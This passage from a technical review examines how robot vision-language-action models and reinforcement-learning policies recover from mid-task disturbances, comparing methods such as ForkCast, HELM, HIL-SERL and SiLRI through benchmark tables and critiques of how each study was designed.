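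Before the robot moves, the model predicts a series of 12 images, called milestones, that show how the task should unfold. After a disturbance, a small selector network compares up to five milestones, from one step back in the series to four steps ahead. The model uses the chosen image as its goal for five action chunks, then goes back to predicting its own images. To train the selector, the researchers injected 400 failures, tried each available milestone after each one, and recorded whether the task succeeded.

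| Disturbance | Size | Bare UD-VLA | With milestone selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper shifted | 4–10 cm | 55.6% | 85.6% |
| Object shifted | 1–6 cm | 57.5% | 73.8% |
| Object laid on its side | 70–100° | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| All runs | | 56.3% | 74.0% |

Milestone selection helped most when only the gripper had moved. The object was still where the milestone images showed it, so the robot could recover by moving its arm. Milestone selection gave no improvement for objects on their sides in three of the four task groups. An object on its side may need a different grasp, which an image of it upright doesn't show. Some of the smallest object shifts, of 1 or 2 cm, may not have needed a recovery.

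The 74.0% success rate depends on a software signal that marks exactly when the disturbance happened. When the system had to detect the problem from joint and gripper readings, success fell to 64.4%, a loss of more than half of the gain. In one task group, starting the repair 10 steps late cut success from 73.3% to 65.8%, and starting 20 steps late cut it to 60.0%, close to the bare model's 58.3%. In its current form, the method also took about 190 seconds to prepare the milestones before the robot could start.

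### Continue, look again or replan

A detector can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ForkCast*, do without one. Each time the model finishes a chunk, from the second chunk onwards, their system compares up to three options:

- Continue with the model's next actions.
- Look again by moving the camera to a better viewpoint, then ask the model for new actions based on that view.
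- Replan by having ordinary motion-planning software take the gripper to the object's estimated position and close it.

A learned predictor estimates how the scene would look 64 control steps later under each option, and a second network scores how far the task would have progressed. The robot carries out the highest-scoring option. After a replan, the VLA resumes from the current camera images. Because continuing is one of the options, the same comparison determines both whether to intervene and how.

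Wen and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on five simulated tasks. In the slip test, the target moved 4 cm at control step 40, during the model's second chunk, so the model received no new image until step 64. In the other test, a thin pillar hid the target from the main camera. Each score comes from 30 runs:

| Strategy | Clean | Object slips | View blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue (bare π0.5) | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
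| Fixed schedule of looking again | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Fixed schedule of replanning | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Random choice | 53.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |

ForkCast more than tripled success after a slip, but so did replanning on a fixed schedule. For this disturbance, the planned grasp accounts for the measured gain, and choosing between options adds nothing. ForkCast also does well when the view is blocked, whereas fixed replanning does worse than the model alone. Across both tests, ForkCast succeeded in 18 of 60 runs and fixed replanning in 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

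The comparison takes about 1.4 seconds to compute, plus the time needed to move the camera. ForkCast also improved success on two real-robot tasks with clear and restricted views, but those trials included no deliberate mid-task changes.

### A monitor and a recovery prompt

*VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) changes only the instruction. A small monitoring network receives recent images from two cameras, joint and gripper readings, and the robot's past actions. It estimates the risk of failure and the current stage of the task, such as approaching or grasping.

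If the risk is at least 40% in four checks in a row, the system discards the remaining planned actions and adds the words "Immediate recovery" and a direction suited to the stage to the original instruction. If the monitor cannot confidently identify the stage, the system adds a general recovery message instead. The same π0.5 model then produces up to 100 recovery actions, after which the system removes the added text.

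In simulation, the researchers added random noise to the robot's actions, moved the target by 10 cm, moved the destination by 10 cm, or did all three. They also tested a monitor with access to the simulator's true object positions, which a real robot would not have:

| Condition | Bare π0.5 | Learned monitor | Monitor with true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Action noise | 85.2% | 88.9% | 89.4% |
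| Target moved | 78.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Destination moved | 77.6% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| All three | 70.7% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

The learned monitor did nearly as well as the one with perfect information, so better detection would add only a little. The added words may not have caused the improvement, because during a recovery the system also requested new actions after every three steps instead of every five. Song and colleagues didn't test a version that discarded the old plan and replanned just as often but kept the original wording, which would have separated the two effects. They also don't say when the objects moved in simulation, so these runs may include changes made before the robot started.

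In the real-robot trials, the researchers moved the target after each run had begun, so these were mid-task tests. Over 120 trials with each method, the uncorrected model averaged a success rate of 82.5% and the corrected one 88.3%. The difference is about seven trials, which is small enough to be due to chance.

### Who chose the disturbances?

All four studies were designed to show that a repair works, and each research team chose its own disturbances, so it could have picked ones that suit the repair and are hard for the bare model. ForkCast explicitly pairs each of its two repairs with one disturbance. The selector in *Back to the Familiar Future* was trained on the same kinds of failure that it later faced, while the bare model had no such training.

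Pairing the runs, as in CoRe's real-robot tests, doesn't answer this objection. It shows that the repair helped with those disturbances, but not that they are typical. Results for π0.5 when an object moves give an idea of how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Clean | Bare π0.5, object moved | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, simulation, 4 cm | 53.3% | 10.0% | 33.3% |
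| *Imagining Recovery*, simulation, 12 cm | not given | 43.8% | 87.5% |
| Song and colleagues, simulation, 10 cm | 93.7% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| *Imagining Recovery*, real, all objects | 97% | 20% | 95% |
| Song and colleagues, real, target only | not given | 82.5% | 88.3% |

The tests differ in their tasks and training as well as their disturbances, so none of these figures can be taken as π0.5's general recovery rate. The smallest movement even produced the lowest score. Song and colleagues' figures count against the suspicion that researchers always choose tests in which the bare model fails badly.

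Undisturbed runs avoid the objection, because any failures in them come from the model itself. The gains on these runs were mostly small. Milestone selection with its own detector raised UD-VLA's success on standard LIBERO from 91.3% to 92.0%, and success reached 93.7% only when a person marked the moment things went wrong. Song and colleagues' method added 0.4 points. ForkCast added 23 points, but the model without it failed almost half of the undisturbed runs, so there were many more failures to fix.

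Pakdamansavoji's comparison of ten policies on CALVIN-MAX is also less open to the objection, because its aim was not to promote one repair. The average loss from mid-motion changes was fairly small. LIBERO-RECOVER and RoboRecover start from failures that policies caused themselves, so they need no injected disturbances.

A VLA can be almost perfect on clean runs and still fail most disturbed runs that it could have completed. The clearest evidence is from CoRe's real-robot trials, where the same trained model succeeded in 58 of 60 clean runs but only 13 of 40 with a physical disturbance. The repaired runs showed that success was usually possible. How often VLAs fail this way in ordinary use is unknown.

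### What a repair layer adds

CoRe mostly helps by returning the robot to a situation the model can already handle. In 270 simulated runs with changed instructions, returning the arm and every object to their starting positions succeeded 88.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the full method. The imagined movement therefore added little to the success rate, but it saved work. The robot moved 0.67 objects per run instead of 1.18 and needed about a third fewer steps afterwards.

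ForkCast's replan option supplies part of the missing skill itself. Without it, π0.5 succeeded in 10.0% of the slip runs, RDT (another VLA) in 3.3% and XR-0 in none. With ForkCast, all three succeeded in between 30% and 33%. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly if the recovery came mainly from their own abilities, so most of it probably came from the planned grasp. ForkCast also raised XR-0's success rate on clean runs from 16.7% to 56.7%, so it made up for ordinary weaknesses as well as poor recovery.

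Milestone selection and recovery prompts leave every movement to the VLA. When they work, the VLA must already have been able to produce a useful action, but didn't when given only the disturbed scene and the original instruction.

Training the model itself to recover can make it perform worse when data is scarce. *Back to the Familiar Future* retrained UD-VLA in three ways, using as many recovery attempts as the selector had learned from. On one group of tasks, success after a disturbance fell from 52.5% to between 25.0% and 48.3%, and success on the standard tasks fell from 93.2% to between 66% and 79%. Gao and colleagues' diffusion policy benefited from such training, but its recovery runs showed complete corrections for one kind of problem, whereas UD-VLA learned from attempts to recover from three kinds of failure.

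## Undoing finished steps

A tester can undo a finished step, for example by taking a cup back off its saucer when the robot has moved on to reaching for the spoon. Tracking the spoon well won't help the robot recover. The policy has to respond to the lost progress, return to an earlier step, and carry on without spoiling the work still in place. Sliding the cup away from an approaching gripper doesn't test this, because the robot is still on the right step and only has to change where it reaches.

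Cheng and colleagues put an object back after the grasp, and Chi and colleagues moved the T-block after the pushing stage. Both tests undid only the most recent step, but in a longer task the lost step can be several steps back.

### Three ways to keep track of a task

Suppose a robot must put a sugar cube in a cup, put the lid on the cup and then move it onto a saucer. One simplified policy estimates its progress from the current image alone. Another marks each step as done and never returns to it. A third keeps a record of finished steps but corrects it whenever the camera shows a change.

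| What the tester does | Current image only | Remembered sequence | Corrected record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the lid off before the cup is moved | Puts the lid back | Moves the open cup | Puts the lid back |
| Takes the cup off the saucer at the end | Puts the cup back | Stops, with every step ticked off | Puts the cup back |
| Takes out the sugar and replaces the lid, in view of the camera | Moves the cup without sugar | Moves the cup without sugar | Opens the cup and adds sugar |

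The robot can detect the first two disturbances from the current image but not the third, because the closed lid hides the fact that the sugar is missing. If the tester removes the sugar while the camera is blocked, even the corrected record will be wrong, and the robot can only find out by lifting the lid.

Some tasks also require memory even when nobody disturbs the robot. *RoboMME* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, includes a task in which the robot picks up and puts down the same block twice, then presses a button. The table can look the same after each round, so the current image may not show how many rounds the robot has finished. In one setup, a vision-language model predicts the next subgoal from the current image and a list of the subgoals it has already predicted. But that list doesn't show whether the robot achieved those subgoals, or whether they have since been undone.

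Real policies don't fit neatly into these columns. A policy that receives only the current image can act as if it remembers a sequence, because the arm's position indicates which stage the task has reached. For example, once the arm has left the saucer, the policy may keep moving it home even when the image shows the cup back on the table.

### Putting a placed block back

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PRTS*, tested this on real robots with their own VLA, also called PRTS, and with π0 and π0.5. In one task, a two-armed robot had to put a block in a target position, and a person interfered in three ways:

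- moving the block before the robot grasped it
- taking the block away while the robot was carrying it, and returning it to the pick-up area
- moving the block back after the robot had placed it, while the arm was returning home.

In another task, a single-armed robot had to assemble three gears. After the robot finished, a person moved one gear back to its starting position. In the other two tasks, throwing away paper and putting shoes in a box, a person removed and reset objects in similar ways.

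π0 largely ignored the changes and kept replaying the phases of the task, so all three block disturbances disrupted it. π0.5 did better with simple interruptions. It followed a block that moved before the grasp and could retry its current step. But when someone reversed a task that was finished or nearly finished, it often behaved as if the task were still complete. This was clearest with the block put back after placement and with the returned gear. PRTS went back and repeated the necessary steps.

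π0.5 was certainly able to assemble the gears. It had succeeded in all 20 undisturbed trials of that task, as had PRTS. Its failure after the reset was therefore a failure to start the right movement again. The arm's position may be part of the reason. If the tester waited until the arm was home before putting the block back, the scene would look just like the start of a new run, and a policy without memory should simply begin again. Moving the block while the arm is still on its way home makes the test harder.

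The tester's choice of gear could matter for a similar reason. Removing the last gear placed recreates a scene from the demonstrations, with two gears in place and one to go, while removing the first leaves a combination that a demonstrator working in a fixed order would never have produced.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran roughly five intervention trials per task. They meant these as qualitative stress tests, so they give no success-rate table. They report that PRTS "consistently recovered", but even if it recovered in all five trials of a task, its true success rate could be as low as about 50%. The difference between PRTS and π0.5 is plausible, but its size is unknown.

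They attribute the recoveries to the way they pretrained PRTS. Besides copying actions, the network learned a score for how likely an action is to lead to the instructed goal. Let l be the instruction, s the current state, a the proposed action, and φ and ψ the network's encodings of the state-action pair and the instruction. Training pushes their product towards

φ(s, a) · ψ(l) ≈ log Q(s, a, l) + constant

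Here Q is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for the time it takes. In a successful demonstration with n steps left, the method approximates Q by 0.995ⁿ, which is 0.61 for 100 steps and 0.13 for 400. Undoing a finished part of the task makes the goal more distant, so Q should fall.

However, the robot doesn't use the score to choose its actions, so the score can only help indirectly, through what the network learned in pretraining. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of PRTS without this objective, but didn't include it in the intervention trials. On LIBERO-Plus, the objective raised the success rate from 56.1% to 72.4% when the arm started in a different pose. That change came before the task began, so the result is only weak evidence about returning to a finished step.

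### When a progress estimate should fall

Some policies output a progress estimate along with each action. *Learning from 10 Demos* (Rana, Abou-Chakra and colleagues, 2024) divides making tea into seven subtasks, each with its own diffusion policy. During training, the progress label rises evenly from 0 at the start of a demonstration to 1 at the end. At run time, the system switches to the next policy once the estimate passes a threshold.

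One test of the policy's progress estimate used a subtask in which the robot turns a cup and then grasps it. A person twice undid the rotation. Each time, the estimate dropped at once, then climbed again as the robot repeated the turn. The policy had learned to tie progress to the state of the cup and gripper, even though the labels came only from elapsed time.

This all happened within one subtask. Rana and colleagues describe a rule for moving to the next policy but none for returning to an earlier one. Suppose the robot has put the cup on the saucer and started on the teapot when someone takes the cup away. The teapot policy receives the gripper's position relative to the teapot, the teapot's rotation and whether the gripper is open. None of these inputs shows that the cup has left the saucer, so the policy's progress estimate should not fall. The vision system tracks all the objects in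 parallel, but the robot would need another rule to act on the cup's removal.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *PALM* and got a different result. Their VLA estimates progress within the current subtask. When they moved a toy grape twice while the robot was trying to pick it up, the estimate dipped briefly after each move, then resumed rising without resetting. They treat this as a sign of robustness, and they saw similar small dips when they changed the lighting or added distracting objects.

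Both responses can be right. Undoing the cup's rotation forces the robot to repeat that work, so progress should drop sharply. If the grape moves before the robot has grasped it, the robot may lose only part of its approach. But a small dip would be a bad sign if someone took the grape out of the bowl after the robot placed it there. PALM's tests included no such case, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that PALM's ability to recover during a task remains limited.

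The estimate did help in ordinary runs. On simulated chains of five instructions, PALM completed an average of 4.48 with it and 4.02 without it. The switching threshold also affected the average, which was 4.48 at 90% but fell to 3.96 at 70%, when the robot moved on too early, and to 4.21 at 100%, when it could get stuck waiting for a perfect score.

A single progress number also has trouble representing a gap in the middle of a task. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, present a model that scores recordings of robots for use in training. It selects the unfinished subtask and estimates how complete that subtask is:

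progress = (k + p) / K

Here k is the number of subtasks before the selected one, p is the progress within it, and K is the total number of subtasks. In a nine-step model aeroplane assembly, a robot halfway through step seven has progress of 6.5/9. If it drops the screw it is inserting, progress falls to 6/9, because the six finished steps still count.

The formula assumes that those six steps stay finished. If a tester undoes only step two, five of the nine steps are still complete, so a simple count gives 5/9. If the model keeps step seven selected, the formula gives at least 6/9, which doesn't reflect the loss. If the model selects step two, progress falls to about 1/9, as though steps three to six had also been undone. A checklist with a separate entry for each step avoids this problem.

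### Silent disturbances between subgoals

In *HELM*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) measure how often robots recover from disturbances between steps. Their protocol, LIBERO-Recovery, uses LIBERO's long simulated tasks. At a randomly chosen boundary between subgoals, the software either shifts an object by up to 5 cm along each axis or switches the gripper between open and closed. No signal marks when the disturbance happens. A run counts as recovered if the robot completes the whole task.

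HELM itself is a set of additions to an existing VLA:

- A memory stores images of completed subgoals, detected failures and regular checkpoints. At each step, software finds the three stored images most similar to the current one and gives the VLA a text description of them.
- A verifier estimates whether the proposed action will lead to failure within five steps.
- A controller responds to a predicted failure by telling the VLA to return to a stored state and try the subgoal again, up to three times.

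| Version | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA alone | 58.4% | 12.3% |
| OpenVLA, told which subgoals are complete | 72.4% | 28.5% |
| HELM without returning to a stored state | 75.2% | 23.1% |
| HELM without memory | 70.3% | 38.4% |
| HELM without the verifier | 73.1% | 41.7% |
| HELM with all three parts | 81.5% | 54.2% |

Memory raises the success rate under disturbance by 15.8 percentage points. Some of that is general improvement, since memory also adds 11.2 points in undisturbed runs. With memory, the system retains 67% of its undisturbed success rate when disturbed, compared with 55% without it. Returning to a stored state matters more, since the system retains only 31% without it. The full system's stated success rate without disturbances is 81.5%, but its scores on individual tasks average 79.6%, so small differences between versions deserve some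 caution.

Telling a policy which steps are finished isn't enough to make it recover reliably. Giving OpenVLA the true completion status of every subgoal as text raised its success rate under disturbance to only 28.5%.

The protocol also doesn't guarantee that a disturbance undoes a finished step. Opening the gripper just after a successful grasp undoes the grasp, but shifting a mug 3 cm inside a cabinet leaves it in the cabinet. The scores from disturbed trials include both kinds of disturbance, as well as some that may have had no effect on the task.

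HELM's memory was also designed largely for the opposite problem, repeating finished work. In one example, OpenVLA tries to put a mug in a cabinet 40 steps after it has already done so. HELM retrieves the earlier image, and OpenVLA moves on to the next subgoal. If a person had taken the mug out in the meantime, that image would be misleading. HELM's controller removes each completed subgoal from its list and then checks only the current one, so its main loop has no explicit check for an earlier step that has been undone. All the tests took place in simulation.

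### Scores that never go back down

Scoring software can make the same mistake as a policy that follows a remembered sequence. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides household tasks into ordered milestones. To soak a pan, for example, the robot has to put the pan in the sink, add a sponge and turn on the water. A tracker checks the current milestone at every simulation step. Once the robot reaches it, the tracker records it permanently and moves on to the next.

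Suppose the robot puts the pan in the sink but knocks it onto the counter while fetching the sponge. If the robot then puts the sponge in the sink and turns on the water, the tracker records three milestones out of three, although the pan is still on the counter. If the robot never turns on the water, the tracker lists turning on the water as the first incomplete milestone and still doesn't record that the pan is out of the sink.

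Wang and colleagues describe the tracker as a measure of how far a run got, not of its final state, and use RoboCasa's official test of task success as their main result. They separately report runs that reached every milestone but failed that test. Some of these occurred in the pan task when the robot's base started in a different place. A step may have come undone, or the official test may have required something the milestones didn't cover.

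Their study changes only the initial conditions and the camera images, so nobody deliberately undoes a step. For tests where someone does, a permanent record would be a poor main score. It would be better to record both the milestones ever reached and the conditions that still hold at the end. In the first pan example, the counts are three and two, which means the robot lost a step and never restored it. The run also has to continue after the first success, because if the simulator stops as soon as the last gear is in place, the tester cannot take one out.

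### Planners that recheck conditions

Robot programmers worked out how to return to an undone step before VLAs existed. A behaviour tree, for instance, arranges conditions and actions in a structure that the software runs through again and again while the robot works. For the cup of sugar, its logic could amount to this list:

1. If the cup is on the saucer with sugar inside and the lid on, stop.
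2. Otherwise, if the cup has sugar inside and the lid on, move it to the saucer.
3. Otherwise, if the cup has sugar inside, put the lid on.
4. Otherwise, take off the lid if necessary and put sugar in.

The robot follows the first rule that applies. If someone removes the lid, rule 3 applies again, so the programmer doesn't need to write a recovery routine for missing lids. Paxton and colleagues used a similar ordering in their 2019 robust logical-dynamical systems, which software can build automatically from a sequential plan. If each action eventually makes an earlier rule apply, the robot will reach its goal once the interference stops.

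Inner Monologue, a system from 2022, gave more of the planning to a language model. The model received text feedback about the scene and whether the last action had worked, then chose what to do next. This let it change the plan after a failure without a complete set of rules written in advance. Zeng, Ding and colleagues point out that the system relied on hand-crafted success detectors.

These systems solved the problem of choosing the next step when the relevant conditions are known. Someone still has to define "sugar inside the cup", the robot has to be able to check it, and each action has to work when started from the disturbed scene. Constant rechecking can also cause mistakes when the check is unreliable. If the arm briefly hides the sugar and the software registers the cup as empty, the robot may add a second cube. Marking a step as permanently finished prevents that mistake, but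 then the robot won't replace sugar that someone has removed.

Newer systems built on vision-language models handle this choice differently. In *MotorMind* (2026), the instructions for replanning after a problem limit the new plan to the remaining steps, and finished ones "must not appear again". This avoids needless repetition, but if a finished step has been undone, the new plan will omit it unless another part of the system reopens it.

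*FastHarness* (2026) describes a reviewer that does check earlier work. In one run, as a robot sorted toy rabbits into a basket, the reviewer found that the next action would drop the third rabbit outside. During the correction, it confirmed that the first two were still in the basket, separately from judging whether the third was now on course. The robot returned to its normal schedule 40 control steps later. Nobody had touched the first two rabbits, so the run didn't test whether the robot would have gone back for a missing one.

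## Recovery learned by reinforcement learning on real robots

Reinforcement learning lets a robot learn from its own misses and drops, so it seems well suited to teaching recovery. Several policies trained this way on real robots have coped well when people interfered with the robots. But people usually also corrected the robots during training, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the robots' own practice.

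### How practice can teach recovery

Suppose a robot has to plug in a USB connector but drops it on the way to the port. It can learn to pick the connector up again as follows:

1. The policy drops the connector in some practice runs, so the training data include scenes with an empty gripper and a connector on the table.
2. The policy's actions vary at random. In some runs the arm carries on to the port with nothing in the gripper, and in others it goes back to the table.
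3. One of the runs in which the arm went back ends with the connector in the port, and the robot receives a reward.
4. A value function learns that going back was the better choice, and training makes that action more likely.

Many systems use a value function that gives a score Q to each action a in each state s. Training moves the score towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. At first, only the final push into the port has a high score. Further updates spread the high score back through earlier actions, eventually reaching the robot's first action after the drop.

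Discounting favours quick repairs. If the only reward is 1 for success, a success n steps away is worth γⁿ. With γ = 0.97, a regrasp that leads to success in 20 steps is worth 0.54, a detour that takes 60 steps is worth 0.16, and carrying on empty-handed is worth nothing. Physical Intelligence gets a similar effect in π*0.6 without discounting. Each step before success subtracts 1 point, so a slow repair scores worse than a quick one, and failure carries a large penalty.

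Behaviour cloning has no such ranking. A cloned policy that copied all its own attempts would just learn to repeat its mistakes.

A robot can learn to recover through practice only if it sometimes succeeds from the bad state. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried reinforcement learning without human help on three tasks, and the robot never succeeded at any of them. Their full system, HIL-SERL, therefore starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and adds human corrections.

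Plots of the gripper's position while HIL-SERL learned to insert a memory card into a motherboard show a funnel forming over time, narrowing towards the slot. Inside the funnel, small changes to an action made a large difference to the score the value function gave it, so the function had learned which movements mattered there. The policy should easily correct a push that leaves the gripper inside the funnel, but it may have little experience to draw on if the gripper ends up far outside.

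### What human takeovers add

During HIL-SERL's training, a person watches the robot and can take over with a hand controller for a few steps. These corrections free the robot when it is stuck and give the value function examples of success from states where the policy would probably have failed. The system stores them with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. Each training batch draws equally from the two collections, so corrections appear more often than their number alone would suggest.

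HG-DAgger is a variant of DAgger in which a person decides when to take control, instead of labelling every state the policy visited. It uses the same kind of takeover as HIL-SERL, but trains the policy to copy the person's corrections. Comparing the two therefore gives some idea of what reinforcement learning adds to the corrections.

Corrections can also limit what the robot learns, because a robot that is always corrected before a mistake gets serious collects little experience of serious mistakes. Luo and colleagues warn that repeated long takeovers ending in success make the value function too optimistic, because its estimates for the policy then include results that the person achieved. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, told operators to let the robot run out of time after a severe error, and to step in earlier only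 if the error happened twice in the same place.

People are also inconsistent about when to take over from a robot. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would take over. More than half of their takeover points differed by over a third of a second between viewings.

### HIL-SERL's results

HIL-SERL succeeded in every evaluation trial, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot, though fitting a timing belt took six hours to learn. The imitation baselines averaged 49.7% success, with 100 trials per task. Most used HG-DAgger, with as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. Luo and colleagues used ordinary behaviour cloning for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, where takeovers were impractical. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging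 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation, as one would expect because discounting rewards favours finishing sooner.

These were undisturbed trials. In separate demonstrations, people interfered in several ways:

- They moved the motherboard while the robot was inserting a memory card.
- They forced grippers open during a handover between two arms and during the assembly of a car dashboard.
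- They bent or moved the timing belt while two arms were fitting it.
- They knocked a USB connector out of the gripper or left it badly gripped.

The robot followed the moving slot, adjusted to the belt and grasped dropped objects again. It also let go of a badly held connector and picked it up at a better angle. Luo and colleagues credit this behaviour to exploration during training, and say it is usually hard to achieve with imitation learning. But they show these recoveries only in pictures and video, and don't report how the imitation policies performed when disturbed.

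Part of the robustness may come from how HIL-SERL represents positions. Each training run starts with the gripper in a random place, and the policy receives the gripper's position relative to that starting point. This changes the policy's inputs in much the same way as moving the target would, so the policy trains on different target positions without anyone moving the motherboard. Luo and colleagues credit this design for the insertions into a moving slot. An imitation policy could use the same representation, so following a moved target isn't necessarily a benefit of reinforcement learning.

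### Counting recoveries

Zhao and colleagues counted disturbed runs for their own method, SiLRI, and for HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and ConRFT. ConRFT trains a vision-language-action model on demonstrations with a mix of imitation and reinforcement learning, then continues training it on the robot with human corrections.

SiLRI varies how closely the policy copies people. It trains the policy to minimise

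[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

where π(s) is the policy's action, β(s) is the average human action in that state and λ(s) is the weight on copying it. The weight grows when the policy strays too far from what people do. In states where people's own actions vary a lot, the policy may stray further before that happens. When picking up a decorative knot, for instance, people move in much the same way, so the policy stays close to them. Hanging the knot on a hook is fiddly and people are inconsistent, so there the value function has more influence.

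The experimenters disturbed four tasks. They moved a bin as the gripper approached its lid, pushed a T-shaped block while the robot was pushing it, and moved the knot just before the robot picked it up. In the last task, they slid a spoon along the rim of a bowl just before the grasp. Each entry shows success without and then with the disturbance, out of 15 trials:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
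|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% → 7% | 93% → 33% | 100% → 47% | 100% → 93% |
| Pushing a T-block | 53% → 27% | 27% → 20% | 47% → 27% | 67% → 47% |
| Hanging a knot | 53% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% → 27% | 47% → 27% | 87% → 60% | 87% → 80% |

The bin task shows most clearly that success in undisturbed runs is a poor guide to recovery. HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL each closed the bin 14 times out of 15 when nobody moved it. When someone moved it, HG-DAgger succeeded once and HIL-SERL five times.

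All three methods that use reinforcement learning kept a larger share of their successes under disturbance than HG-DAgger did. Over all four tasks, HG-DAgger kept 30% (43 to 13), HIL-SERL 48% (25 to 12), ConRFT 57% (35 to 20) and SiLRI 77% (53 to 41). But HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger completed almost the same number of disturbed runs, and HG-DAgger did at least as well as HIL-SERL on every task except the bin. Each entry comes from only 15 trials, so small differences between methods mean little.

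SiLRI's largest drop was on the knot task. The arm usually reached the knot's new position, but the gripper failed to close. Plain behaviour cloning controlled the gripper, while reinforcement learning helped train the arm's movements. Imitation may have been the weaker part, or closing the gripper at the right moment may be harder than moving the arm to the right place.

### Why HIL-SERL did worse than in its own paper

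HIL-SERL never hung the knot and managed the undisturbed spoon task less than half the time, a long way from the perfect scores that Luo and colleagues reported. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- Zhao and colleagues used different tasks and moved objects by up to 30 cm in each direction. They put the range in earlier work at under 10 cm.
- They left the gripper free to rotate, which gave the robot many more movements to explore.
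- They trained each policy for 40 to 65 minutes, less than most of HIL-SERL's original tasks needed.
- They gave the policy the gripper's absolute position, not its position relative to the start of the run.

The last change could matter especially in the disturbed trials, because it removes the feature Luo and colleagues credit for coping with a moving target. Zhao and colleagues themselves emphasise the larger space to explore. They also say that workspace limits are crucial for training HIL-SERL and ConRFT efficiently, while SiLRI and HG-DAgger use them mainly for safety.

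The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing method, who chose the tasks, training times and disturbances. To make it fair, they used the same network design and settings for HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI, and had the same person supervise all the methods on a given task. But the results only show how HIL-SERL performs with a short training time and a large workspace, and it might recover much better in the conditions it was designed for.

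### Longer training and rougher handling

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with diffusion policies trained on demonstrations. It then alternates between collecting the policy's own attempts and retraining on the growing dataset, and finishes with a shorter period of reinforcement learning directly on the robot. The method treats each denoising step as a separate decision and credits every step with the outcome of the resulting action. It also limits how far each update can change the policy, which reduces the risk of a sudden drop in performance.

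Across eight tasks, the better of two imitation policies averaged 67.8% without disturbances. Retraining on the robot's own attempts raised this to 91.8%, and the final stage to 100%. The experimenters then interfered with some of the finished policies, none of which had trained with such disturbances:

| Task | Disturbance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | Pulling or dragging it during the grasp | 90% |
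| Folding a towel | Pulling or dragging it before the fold | 90% |
| Unscrewing a nut | Turning it the wrong way for up to four seconds | 100% |
| Pushing a T-block | Dragging the block several times | 100% |
| Folding a box | Dragging, pushing and tapping it | 100% |

The average score under disturbance was 96%. These are strong results, and some of the disturbances were repeated or lasted longer than moving an object once. However, Lei and colleagues report scores under disturbance only for the policies trained with reinforcement learning. Without the same tests on the original diffusion policies, it is unclear how much reinforcement learning improved recovery.

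RL-100 achieved a perfect score on the disturbed T-block, compared with SiLRI's 47%, but it trained for much longer. It averaged 115 demonstrations and about 1,000 practice runs per task, or roughly 14 hours of data collection, while SiLRI used 20 demonstrations and an hour of training. For the T-block, RL-100 also rewarded the robot throughout the run for bringing the block closer to its target position, whereas SiLRI rewarded it only at the end.

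### Disturbances that follow a rule

A person's pushes vary from one to the next. In *GAINS*, software applied the disturbances in four simulated tasks. It added random noise to the robot's actions for five steps while the robot was picking up a cube, and for ten while it was arranging boxes. In the cabinet task, the software waited until the gripper touched the cabinet, then either added noise or forced the gripper away from the handle. In the rope-straightening task, it waited until the gripper touched the rope, then doubled the commanded movement for two steps and, in half the runs, also reversed its vertical direction.

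The software applied these disturbances only during the tests, which had 100 trials per method. GAINS, the method being tested, recovered in 80.3% of runs on average, which Zhang and colleagues report as 43% better than HIL-SERL.

GAINS learns a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average score. Before each step, it compares several actions from the policy and chooses the one whose worse predicted outcomes are best. Training also subtracts a point for the step just before a person takes over, so the robot learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers.

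The corrections in these simulations came from expert policies, although people still decided when to use them. The experts had trained with noise added to their actions, so they had practised recovering from disturbances very similar to those in the test. Every method learned with the experts' help, so the results can't show how well the robots would have recovered without it. For the boxes and the rope, Zhang and colleagues had also trained the experts with GAINS. That may have given their method an advantage on those tasks, because its policy may learn more easily from an expert of the same kind. Several members of the team had also worked on SiLRI, so this isn't an independent check of the earlier result for HIL-SERL.

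### VLAs that learn from practice

Physical Intelligence applied reinforcement learning to a much larger model, π*0.6. The company's method, Recap, uses a value function to label actions in the training data as good or bad, except for human corrections, which it always labels as good. The model receives these labels as text, and at run time it is always given the "good" label. This lets the model learn from failed attempts without copying them.

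Learning from practice and corrections more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also recovered from some failures that arose naturally. For example, flattened boxes sometimes stuck together, and the robot put the extra ones back.

Two of the experiments used no corrections, so they help show what practice alone can do. In one, the robot learned to fold T-shirts and shorts over two rounds of 300 attempts. Its success rate rose above 90% in the first round, and by the end it completed about 50% more items per hour. In the other, the shirt was initially laid out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

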